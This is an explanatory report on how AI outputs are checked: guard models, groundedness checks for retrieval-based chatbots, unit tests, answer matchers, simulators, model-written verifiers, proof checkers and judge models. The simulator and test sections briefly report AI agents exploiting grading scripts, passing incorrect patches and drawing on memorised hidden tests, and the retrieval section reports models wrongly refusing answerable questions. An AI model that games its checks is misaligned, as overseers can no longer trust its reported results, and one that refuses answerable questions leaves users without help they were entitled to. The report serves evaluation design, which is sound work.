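| Aegis 2.0 | 27.7% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 14.1% | 4.9% | 28.7% | 30.1% |

Both error rates fell overall, which moving a threshold could not have achieved. But the gains on new material are probably smaller, because Lenin and colleagues chose the content of the new responses partly by studying errors on these same six benchmarks. Although they excluded copies and near-copies of the test items, the new training data still targeted the kinds of mistakes found on the benchmarks.

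Two failed attempts show why the pairs matter. In one, relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, without adding unsafe twins, halved the false-block rate. But the share of harmful responses that the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points, because it began to treat whole topics as safe. In the other, different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. The share of pairs that the guard judged correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on the benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points, probably because it had learned, at least partly, to recognise each model's writing style.

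The bank could use the same method on a small scale. For each kind of advice it forbids, it could have one model write two replies to the same customer, one recommending a fund and one explaining how the fund works. It should keep each pair together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the guard might pass the test by recognising a topic it had already seen.

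## Checking whether statements are supported by their sources

A guard model trained on the bank's rules would pass a reply that explains how a fund works but gets its annual fee wrong, because the reply contains no recommendation. Catching the error requires comparing the reply with a document that states the fee. Many chatbots already receive such documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can answer from them. The model may still misread a passage or add details of its own.

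A groundedness check looks for passages that support each statement in the answer. Researchers call unsupported statements hallucinations. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) distinguishes baseless hallucinations, which add something the passages don't mention, from conflicting ones, which contradict the passages.

### From an answer to a verdict

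Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot about returning a lamp, and the search finds two passages:

1. "Customers may return unused lamps within 30 days of delivery. The customer pays the return postage."
2. "To make a claim under the warranty, send us your order number and a photo of the fault."

The chatbot replies: "You can return an unused lamp within 30 days of delivery (passage 1). Return postage is free (passage 1). The lamp has a two-year warranty (passage 2)."

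Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a check that would handle this reply in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each a single statement that makes sense on its own.
2. A judge model compares each claim with short, overlapping stretches of the sources, by default 25 sentences at a time. It labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
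3. The judge model reads all the sources together and confirms or changes each label.
4. Software combines the labels. One contradicted or unmentioned claim is enough to flag the whole answer.

| Claim | What the cited passage contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can return unused lamps within 30 days of delivery | The same rule | Supported |
| Return postage is free | The customer pays | Contradicted |
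| The lamp has a two-year warranty | How to make a claim, but no duration | Not mentioned |

The third claim is the easiest to miss because its citation leads to a real passage about the warranty. The claim would pass a check that only confirmed that the passage exists and is on topic.

Splitting can introduce errors. Yu and colleagues give the splitting model only the answer, so that the sources can't influence how it words the claims. For a similar reason, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the model copy claims word for word, because a paraphrase might hide a mistake by correcting it. The claims must also keep their qualifiers. Without "unused", the first claim would be broader than the shop's policy. A claim that is too large causes a different problem. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala,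 van Stein and Plaat (2026) give the example "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported only the prison term, so deleting the whole claim also removed the correct half.

Some systems score a claim by its similarity to the sources. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) computes this product for each passage and keeps the highest:

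score = similarity(question, passage) × similarity(claim, passage)

This is a reasonable way to find the relevant passage, but a passage can be similar to a claim without supporting it. The warranty claim would probably score well because passage 2 is also about the warranty.

The third step is needed because the evidence for a claim may be spread out. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the claim that verified new users can get one seven-day extension of a free trial depended on three separate sentences. No stretch of text contained all three, so the claim looked unsupported until the judge model read everything together. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) reports the same weakness in systems that judge retrieved passages one at a time.

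Rereading everything helped the check catch more hallucinated answers on two test sets, but made its flags less accurate on one of them. On the first set, the check missed 28.2% of hallucinated answers instead of 34.5%, and about 85% of its flags were still correct. On the second, larger set, misses fell from 11.9% to 8.0%, but the share of flags that were correct also fell, from 81.1% to 78.1%. The whole procedure also takes a lot of computation. For an answer with 18 claims and 100 sentences of source text, steps 2 and 3 take 126 calls to the judge model.

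The strict rule in step 4 makes it hard for long answers to pass. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of good claims, and these errors are independent, it will block about 30% of correct answers that contain 18 claims. A system can avoid this by removing or marking the rejected claims instead of blocking the whole answer.

### Comparing several answers

Other checks need no sources. SelfCheckGPT, the best-known example, has the model answer the same question several more times and measures how well the new answers agree with the original. The idea is that a model tends to repeat what it has learned well, while invented details vary between answers.

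Agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence in a RAG system, because every attempt starts from the same passages and can misread them in the same way. If the chatbot writes "two-year warranty" each time because that is a common duration, the answers agree and the check misses the error. Yu and colleagues tested a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares ten extra answers, and it caught only 14% of the hallucinated answers in one test set and 17% in another.

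Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* with another version, which used three extra answers and a threshold chosen to maximise F1. On a related test set, it caught over 90% of hallucinated answers, but only 21% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Comparing answers is therefore mainly useful when there is no source to check against.

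### Supported by a wrong source

A statement can be supported by its source and still be false. If the shop shortened its return period to 14 days last month but the collection still contains the old policy, the check will pass a claim of 30 days and flag the correct answer of 14 days as a contradiction.

Even official sources have gaps. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools against a compilation of state unemployment insurance laws by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. One tool, STARA, seemed to be right 83% of the time. When the researchers checked its apparent errors against the statutes, they found that the attorneys had overlooked many provisions, including self-employment programmes in five states. After the researchers corrected for these omissions, STARA's accuracy was 92%.

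In law, a source can also be genuine and accurately quoted but no longer valid. A judgment overturned by a higher court still contains the sentence a lawyer wants to cite. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support depends on the jurisdiction, date and status of the source. A groundedness check therefore needs dates and status labels on each document, and someone has to keep them current.

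### Natural errors and artificial ones

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues re-evaluated five detectors on four collections of answers with sources. Three of the detectors were judge models with different prompts, one was SelfCheckGPT, and one was a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Every detector had an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, but none reached 0.7 on the three collections of naturally occurring errors.

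The errors in HaluEval are artificial because its developers prompted GPT-3.5 to write wrong answers. These differ from correct answers in ways that have little to do with the sources. When Chen and colleagues plotted embeddings of the answers, the wrong ones in HaluEval formed a separate group, while natural errors were mixed in with the correct answers. A detector trained on HaluEval can therefore learn to recognise the style of a deliberately wrong answer, whereas a natural error usually occurs in an otherwise ordinary answer and may be just one wrong date.

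F1 also depends on how common bad answers are. They make up half of HaluEval, but only about 18% of the answers tested from RAGTruth, a collection of natural errors, and 35% of Chen and colleagues' own collection, TRIVIA+. Readers can use the published scores to calculate the two error rates, which don't depend on this share.

| Detector | Test set | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | F1 |
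|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model, basic prompt | HaluEval | 13% | 24% | 0.83 |
| | RAGTruth | 14% | 20% | 0.62 |
| | TRIVIA+ | 18% | 29% | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned model | HaluEval | 1% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| | RAGTruth | 30% | 9% | 0.67 |
| | TRIVIA+ | 23% | 30% | 0.66 |

The judge model distinguished good answers from bad about equally well on HaluEval and RAGTruth, so its lower F1 on RAGTruth comes almost entirely from the smaller share of bad answers there. The fine-tuned model, however, was much worse at making this distinction on RAGTruth. Artificial errors are therefore most misleading when used to test detectors trained on them.

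Checks also perform worse on long sources. On TRIVIA+, the fine-tuned model's F1 was 0.73 on sources under 1,000 characters and 0.50 on those over 5,000. The basic judge model fell from 0.71 to 0.62, the smallest drop of the five. Part of these drops could again come from a different share of bad answers. Even so, a bank whose chatbot answers from long fund prospectuses should test its check on prospectuses.

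### Errors that nobody labelled

Human annotators miss some natural errors because they must compare every detail of an answer with a long source. Individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right only about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence.

RAGTruth's original labels missed most of the errors in at least part of the collection. When two annotators independently reviewed 408 of its answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then rechecked the full test set of 2,675 answers and reported 1.68 times more hallucinations than in the original labels. When a detector correctly flags an unlabelled error, the flag is counted as a false block, so incomplete labels make good detectors look too strict.

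Mulakkayala and colleagues had this problem with a check based on RAGTruth's original labels. Their verifier caught 86% of the claims that overlapped with a labelled error, but only 40% of its flags were correct according to the labels. It also led the system to edit 83.5% of the 176 answers in the experiment that the labels marked as clean. The researchers could not tell whether these edits removed overlooked errors or damaged good answers. Both probably happened, given how many errors the labels missed elsewhere.

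Using a language model to write the labels is cheaper but can inflate the scores of detectors that work in a similar way. One of Chen and colleagues' judge models had an F1 of 0.69 against human labels, but 0.93 against labels that a language model had produced with the same prompt, minus the judge's three worked examples. Yu and colleagues' corrections may have a milder form of this bias, since a language model chose which 1,546 answers the researchers reviewed. However, they also inspected 70 of the other answers and found that over 98% of the labels were right. Statistical methods can correct for some label errors, but they need a smaller set of reliable labels.

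### A financial service in use

Field data on groundedness are rare. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, report on an internal field test of a deployed Korean financial chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. Human assessors reviewed 2,265 of its answers and flagged 960 as faulty in some way. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers in detail and confirmed 224 hallucinations, or 51.6%. Cho and colleagues applied this share to all 960 flagged answers:

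960 × 0.516 ÷ 2,265 = 21.9%

The estimate assumes that the 526 uninspected flagged answers resemble the inspected ones. The rate would be 9.9% if none of them contained a hallucination and 33.1% if all of them did. The estimate also assumes that the assessors missed no hallucinations. If 5% of the 1,305 unflagged answers contained hallucinations, the rate would rise to about 24.8%.

| Type of hallucination | Confirmed cases |
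|---|---|
| Added something the documents don't support | 82 |
| Answered although the documents lacked the answer | 65 |
| Contradicted the documents or the conversation | 45 |
| Didn't address the question | 21 |
| Refused although the documents had the answer | 11 |

The last two types are not strictly failures of groundedness, because an irrelevant answer may be fully supported and a refusal contains no claim to check. Excluding them lowers the estimate to about 18.8%. The other flagged answers had faults such as outdated reference documents, which a groundedness check would not have detected.

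On Cho and colleagues' own benchmark, where half the answers contain a hallucination, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 84% of the hallucinated answers, and 88% of its flags were correct. If only 21.9% of answers contained a hallucination, about 68% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. The real figure could be lower, because the researchers used language models to insert the benchmark's errors.

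### Legal research

Law has the longest public record of these failures, because opposing lawyers and judges check citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Specialised legal research tools retrieve real statutes and judgments, but they can still hallucinate. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study seems to have tested older versions. It also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool.

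Afane and colleagues tested both companies' tools for comparing state laws on 1,647 yes/no questions. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. Westlaw's tended to report laws that didn't exist, while Lexis's missed 71% of existing laws. These results may understate the tools' accuracy because the researchers had to shorten the background information to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit, and they corrected the official compilation's mistakes only for STARA, which some of them had helped to develop.

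Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, checked the answers of eight experimental systems claim by claim. Between 8% and 46% of answers to questions about Luxembourg's civil code contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. For questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the range was 20% to 48%. One system using GPT-5 averaged 18 claims per answer on the GDPR. Only 1.5% of its claims were faulty, but 20% of its answers contained at least one faulty claim. A lawyer checking such an answer would have to read many correct claims to find a wrong one. The paper also reports contradicted claims separately, but these figures are hard to interpret because, for several systems, they exceed the total for unsupported and contradicted claims combined.

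### Looking up citations, quotations and figures

Software can do some checks without a language model's judgment. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a tool that requests each cited web address and looks it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The archive helps to distinguish a page that has disappeared from one that never existed.

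Database lookups can leave many references unresolved. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, searched two bibliographic databases for 17,443 references that four models had written without search tools. The searches confirmed at most 47.5% of any model's references and left between 36% and 61% unresolved. An audit of 100 references suggested that many of the unresolved ones were fabricated.

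A cited page can be real and relevant without supporting the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined research reports written by 14 models with web search. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages fitted the topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 use its search tools up to 150 times instead of twice, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the checking software treated each citation as meant to support all the uncited sentences before it in the passage.

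In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Apurv Verma (2026) measured how well language models detect wrong citations in legal texts. He replaced correct citations with wrong ones and gave the models the text of the cited page or document. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When he changed only the page number within the right case, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. For about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 stated that the page expressly contained something that was not there.

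A simple text search could have prevented many of these misses, provided that it allowed for small changes such as a bracketed capital letter. Among the wrong-page citations with a quotation that GPT-5 accepted, the quotation was absent from the page 92% of the time. Verma instead told the models to check the quotation and the page themselves. All of them caught more errors, but they also flagged more correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best trade-off on court opinions. It caught 51.5% of the errors, up from 36.5%, while its false flags rose from 4.1% to 5.1%.

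Software can check figures in a similar way. Before accepting a rewritten claim, Mulakkayala and colleagues' system looks for numbers, dates and names that don't occur in the source. This would catch the invented two-year warranty, but not a reply that gave the shop's 30-day return period as its delivery time.

Lookups also depend on which sources the checker can access. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave GPT-5 tools for searching legal databases and asked it to find errors they had inserted into excerpts from briefs. It caught 84.4% of the errors but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page information. Its F1 of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its flags matched inserted errors. Some of the other flags may have been correct, because the system also found several real mistakes in briefs written before lawyers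 used language models.

### Showing the evidence and declining to answer

A reviewer can confirm a verdict more quickly if it comes with the passage it is based on. Yu and colleagues' check returns supporting or contradicting sentences for each claim. When it correctly detected a contradiction, its evidence matched the human-marked evidence with an F1 of 54.8%, compared with 35.7% for a single prompt. Because judge models sometimes generate supporting text that isn't in the source, the check should require exact quotations, and software should confirm that they appear there.

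A model should decline to answer when the sources don't contain the answer. Models err both by declining questions the sources do answer and by answering questions they don't. Cho and colleagues gave two models the same 404 questions, some of them unanswerable from the passages provided. GPT-4o wrongly declined 186 times and wrongly answered 14 times, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly declined three times and wrongly answered 44 times.

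Questions with a false premise are especially likely to mislead AI systems. For example, Das and colleagues asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although it has no such requirement. When the systems were given 26 false-premise questions about the GDPR written by a legal expert, between 11.5% and 53.9% of their answers contained an unsupported or contradicted claim.

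The check must also recognise when a refusal to answer is justified. Cho and colleagues found that commercial models were good at spotting unjustified refusals but often treated justified ones as errors too. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to decide whether the passages contain an answer before judging the response. It classified 75% of refusals correctly, compared with 43% for a version trained without this step and 68% for the best commercial model.

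## Tests and other programs that check answers

A groundedness check requires judging whether a passage supports a claim. When the output is a program, a number, a series of actions or a formal proof, ordinary software can often check it by running it or computing with it. The verdict then depends less on interpretation, but it covers only what the software ran or compared.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
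|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | All other inputs, and qualities such as readability |
| Answer matching | The final answer equals the reference answer | Whether the reasoning is valid and the reference is right |
| Simulator | The actions had the required result in a copy of the system | Side effects outside the comparison, and differences from the real system |
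| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement expresses what its author meant |

### A wrong program that passes its tests

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give an example from MBPP, a collection of simple programming tasks. The task is to find the difference between the first even number in a list and the first odd one. GPT-3.5 wrote a program with the same mistake as this shorter version:

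```python
def difference(numbers):
    even = next(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
    odd = next(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1)
    return abs(even - odd)
```

The mistake is `abs`, which removes the minus sign from a negative result.

| Input | Correct result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 8, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7, 7, 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 9 | −7 | 7 |

If the first three rows are the tests, the program passes, because the even number is larger in each row. Developers often measure test coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Any one of these tests runs every line, so coverage is 100%. Coverage can reveal untested code but not untested inputs.

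Stroebl and colleagues inspected ten programs that passed the standard tests of two benchmarks but failed longer tests. Most had errors in logic or mishandled unusual inputs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

### Adding edge cases and properties

Developers can add edge cases by hand, such as negative numbers, duplicates and empty lists, or have software generate thousands of inputs. In random lists, the first odd number is larger than the first even one about half the time, so a developer who runs ten random tests would miss the `abs` mistake only about once in 1,000 attempts. But if a mistake affects one input in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

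Each generated input also needs a correct result, which usually comes from a trusted reference program. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to two similar collections, HumanEval and MBPP. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19–29%.

Longer tests can also be wrong. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only about half of the programs that passed MBPP's original tests and failed the extended ones were incorrect. Some tasks don't specify what should happen in unusual cases, such as an empty list, so a test that requires one particular behaviour rejects reasonable programs. Stroebl and colleagues had to drop 28 MBPP tasks because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly due to a fault in how the tests handled large numbers.

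In a property test, software tries many inputs and checks a rule that should hold for all of them. The test doesn't need reference results. For the function above, reversing the sign of every number in the list should reverse the sign of the result. The faulty program breaks this rule on every list that has both an even and an odd number. For example, it returns 3 for both "4, 1" and "−4, −1", but the correct result for the second list is −3.

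A property can also be too weak to expose a fault. The rule that the result is always odd is true, but the faulty program also satisfies it. A program that subtracted the numbers in the wrong order would satisfy the sign rule, though the original three tests would catch it. Properties therefore work best together with worked examples.

Developers can find gaps in a set of tests with mutation testing, in which software makes small changes to a correct program and reruns the tests. Adding `abs` to a correct version of this function would leave all three tests passing, so the developer would know to add a case where the odd number is larger.

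### Why a new generator needs a new measurement

The miss rate of a fixed set of tests depends on which model wrote the programs. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) took programs by 17 models, released by Stroebl and colleagues, and used HumanEval+ to decide which were correct. HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. The models ranked in almost the same order by accuracy as by miss rate, with a correlation of 0.97. Iyengar found nearly the same correlation for ten models on MBPP+, and the two rankings also matched for three models on CodeContests, a set of competition problems.

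This is likely because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs, while a weak model's wrong programs often fail on ordinary inputs. The models also fail on different tasks, and the tasks that strong models still get wrong may have weaker tests.

Stroebl and colleagues' own result seems to contradict this. They found that among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. Both results can be true, because they calculated the share of passing programs that were wrong, while Iyengar calculated the share of wrong programs that passed. The table uses Iyengar's two miss rates and assumes that the weaker model is right 10% of the time, the stronger one 85%, and that the tests never reject a correct program.

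| Per 1,000 programs | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong | 900 | 150 |
| Wrong but passing | about 14 | about 47 |
| Miss rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

Suppose a developer switches from the weaker model to the stronger one without remeasuring the miss rate. Users still benefit, since a program that passes is now more likely to be correct. But the developer will greatly underestimate the remaining risk, because at the old rate about two wrong programs per 1,000 would pass, and the real number is about 47.

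When a developer switches to a new generator, they can adjust a check that returns a score by resetting the threshold for passing. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to check answers to mathematics problems from two Llama models of different sizes. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed more of the larger Llama model's wrong answers than of the smaller one's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, which is what chance would produce. Unit tests have no threshold to reset, so the developer has to write better tests.

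### Tests that reject correct programs

Developers often write tests for one particular solution, so correct programs that solve the problem differently can fail them. This happened in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug description and the project's code, and writes a change, called a patch. The tests come from the project's own fix, and the model doesn't see them.

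OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit, published in February, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

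The audited tasks were ones that a model often failed, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole set is probably lower. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share would be 16.4%. But the audit was unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an attacker, after repeated attempts, found incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

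Tests with unstated requirements also favour models that saw the solution during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, but the fault human reviewers chose most often, for 9.4% of all tasks, was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass.

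Project maintainers may also reject code that passes the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass, after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

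A summary of the study, daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, lists poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the bug among the reasons for rejection. A badly written patch that works counts as a miss if the tests are supposed to predict what a project will accept, but not if they only have to show that the bug is gone. METR's figure may be too pessimistic for current agents, because the patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, and those agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

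### Matching answers in mathematics

Answer matchers usually convert the final answer to a standard form before comparing it with the reference answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based matchers accepted were correct. But the matchers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions.

Many of these false blocks come from formatting. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference, as 0.5 is to 1/2. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. One matcher also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, presumably because it tolerated an error of 0.01%. Developers can find both kinds of fault by running the matcher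 on several rewritten forms of each reference answer and on a few slightly wrong answers.

A matching answer doesn't show that the reasoning was valid. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method fails on almost every other fraction. Invalid reasoning matters little to someone who only needs the number, but a lot to a student learning the method.

### Trying actions in a simulator

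A simulator carries out an agent's actions in a copy of the real system, and a check then inspects the result. Suppose the shop's agent has to refund the $49.90 lamp. The simulator loads a saved copy of the order database and runs the agent's commands, and the check compares the final records with the required ones. This check accepts any sequence of commands that produces the right records, whereas one that compared the commands with a fixed list might block an agent for looking up the order twice.

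If the check compares only the refund record, it will pass an agent that also deletes another customer's order, so it should compare the whole database and treat any unexpected change as a fault. The simulated system can also differ from the real one. A real payment service sometimes times out, and an agent that retries might refund the customer twice. The check would miss this error in a simulator where every payment succeeds immediately.

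The agent should not be able to alter the check or read its expected results. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 leading models in which agents exploited weaknesses in the grading scripts at rates of up to 22.3%.

### Verifiers that models write

Writing a separate check for every task takes time, so developers may ask a model to do it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 19 models and 222 tasks involving tool calls, simulated systems and code. For each task, a model received the instructions and the environment and wrote a program to accept valid solutions and reject invalid ones. Yin and colleagues then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

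The verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones, depending on which model wrote the verifiers. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. Its verifiers accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Verifiers for tool calls accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on average, compared with 40.2% for code and 27.7% for simulated systems.

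Many of the verifiers rejected every solution. Such a verifier is useless, but it raises the average rejection rate because it never accepts a bad solution. In four runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 verifiers did this, and they caused over 93% of the wrong rejections. The other verifiers therefore wrongly rejected only about 3% of valid solutions.

A single unjustified condition can make a verifier reject every valid solution. In one banking task, a verifier written by GPT-6 Astra had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup the task allowed. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that lookup. The model's own test solution didn't use it, but that solution never passed either, because the model had used up its allowance for running code.

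Other verifiers passed their authors' tests, but those tests contained the same mistakes as the verifiers. One verifier for a software task rejected changes to certain files, and the model that wrote it had tested it only with changes to other files. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

Testing a verifier on one correct solution is enough to expose one that rejects everything. Finding narrower faults requires valid solutions that take a different approach, such as changing a different file. Yin and colleagues also suggest tracing every condition in the verifier back to the task's instructions and keeping part of the allowance for testing the final version.

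Verifiers that people wrote for established benchmarks also had faults, which led Yin and colleagues to discard 45 of their original 267 tasks. Some of these verifiers failed open. In 35 of the discarded tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another, the check looked for an alert in a web browser and passed the output if the browser failed to start.

### What a proof checker settles

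Proof checkers such as Lean verify each step of a proof written in a formal language. If the checker works correctly and the proof adds no assumptions of its own, passing the check means the formal statement is proved. The proof covers every case the statement describes, so no inputs are left untested. A rejection is less informative, since the statement may be true even if this proof has a gap.

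People must still confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program for the even-and-odd task is correct, and defines the difference using Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0. Subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the statement would define the result for "2, 9" as 0 instead of −7. A program that wrongly returned 0 could then have a valid proof of correctness.

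A statement can also be easy to prove because its conditions contradict each other. Any claim about whole numbers that are both even and odd is true, because no such numbers exist.

Such errors occur even in published collections of formal problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 errors, including statements with no real content and others that nobody could prove. Using a model to translate ordinary answers into formal statements adds another source of error. Gupta and Joshi describe one system that translated answers before proving them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

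Reviewers can test a formal statement much as developers test a program. They can apply the definitions to a few examples, such as the difference between 2 and 9, and find at least one case that satisfies all the conditions. A second person can translate the statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original. These checks take much less time than checking a long proof by hand, but the reviewer has to understand both the subject and the formal language.

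## Language models and people as reviewers

Tests and proof checkers can only check properties that software can compute. It usually takes judgement to decide whether a bank's explanation of a fund is misleading, or whether a summary leaves out an article's main point, so developers give such questions to a judge model or a person.

### How a judge model reaches a verdict

A judge model gets its task from a prompt. For the bank's chatbot, the prompt might contain the customer's question, the draft reply, an extract from the fund's prospectus, a rubric (a list of criteria) and instructions on how to state the verdict. The criteria might be that the reply doesn't recommend a product, includes every fee the customer asked about, and doesn't make the fund sound safer than the prospectus does. The judge writes an answer for each criterion, and software then applies a rule, such as blocking the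 reply if it fails any of them.

A judge can answer yes or no to each criterion, score the whole output, or pick the better of two outputs. Much of the research on bias uses such comparisons, but an output check needs them only when the system has several drafts to choose from.

A strong judge can't make up for a bad rubric. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to satisfy medical rubrics, with a strong judge grading its answers. Judges that saw no rubric preferred the model's answers from before this training on 78.4% of prompts, presumably because the rubrics left out qualities that make an answer useful.

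### Order, length and familiar style

To test for order bias, researchers show a judge the same two outputs twice, swapping their order the second time. A judge that picks the first output both times is responding to position rather than content. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models write summaries of similar length for 200 Guardian science articles. Four judges then chose between pairs of summaries. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article.

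Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that answer order had a much smaller effect on five models from 2026. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than resending the same prompt did. For GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 21 and 37. Newer models probably explain part of the difference between the two studies, but the material also differed. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was known to be better, while Zarei and colleagues used summaries that were very similar. Order probably matters most when a judge sees little other difference between the answers.

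Even recent judges differ in how much order affects their verdicts, so developers should run the swap test on the judge they use. On one collection of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 comparisons in which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict and only 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The test should also include repeated calls without a swap, because verdicts can change even when the order doesn't. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that two judges changed some verdicts on identical comparisons, even with the randomness setting at zero.

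Length is harder to test because a longer text may be better. Among comparisons that had a winner, the longer summary won 74% before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths and 57% afterwards. Before the change, the winner was only about 14 words longer on average, though some of the extra words may have added useful facts. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing twelve judges with human annotators. In most of its breakdowns by criterion and language, more than half of the judges chose the longer response more often than people did.

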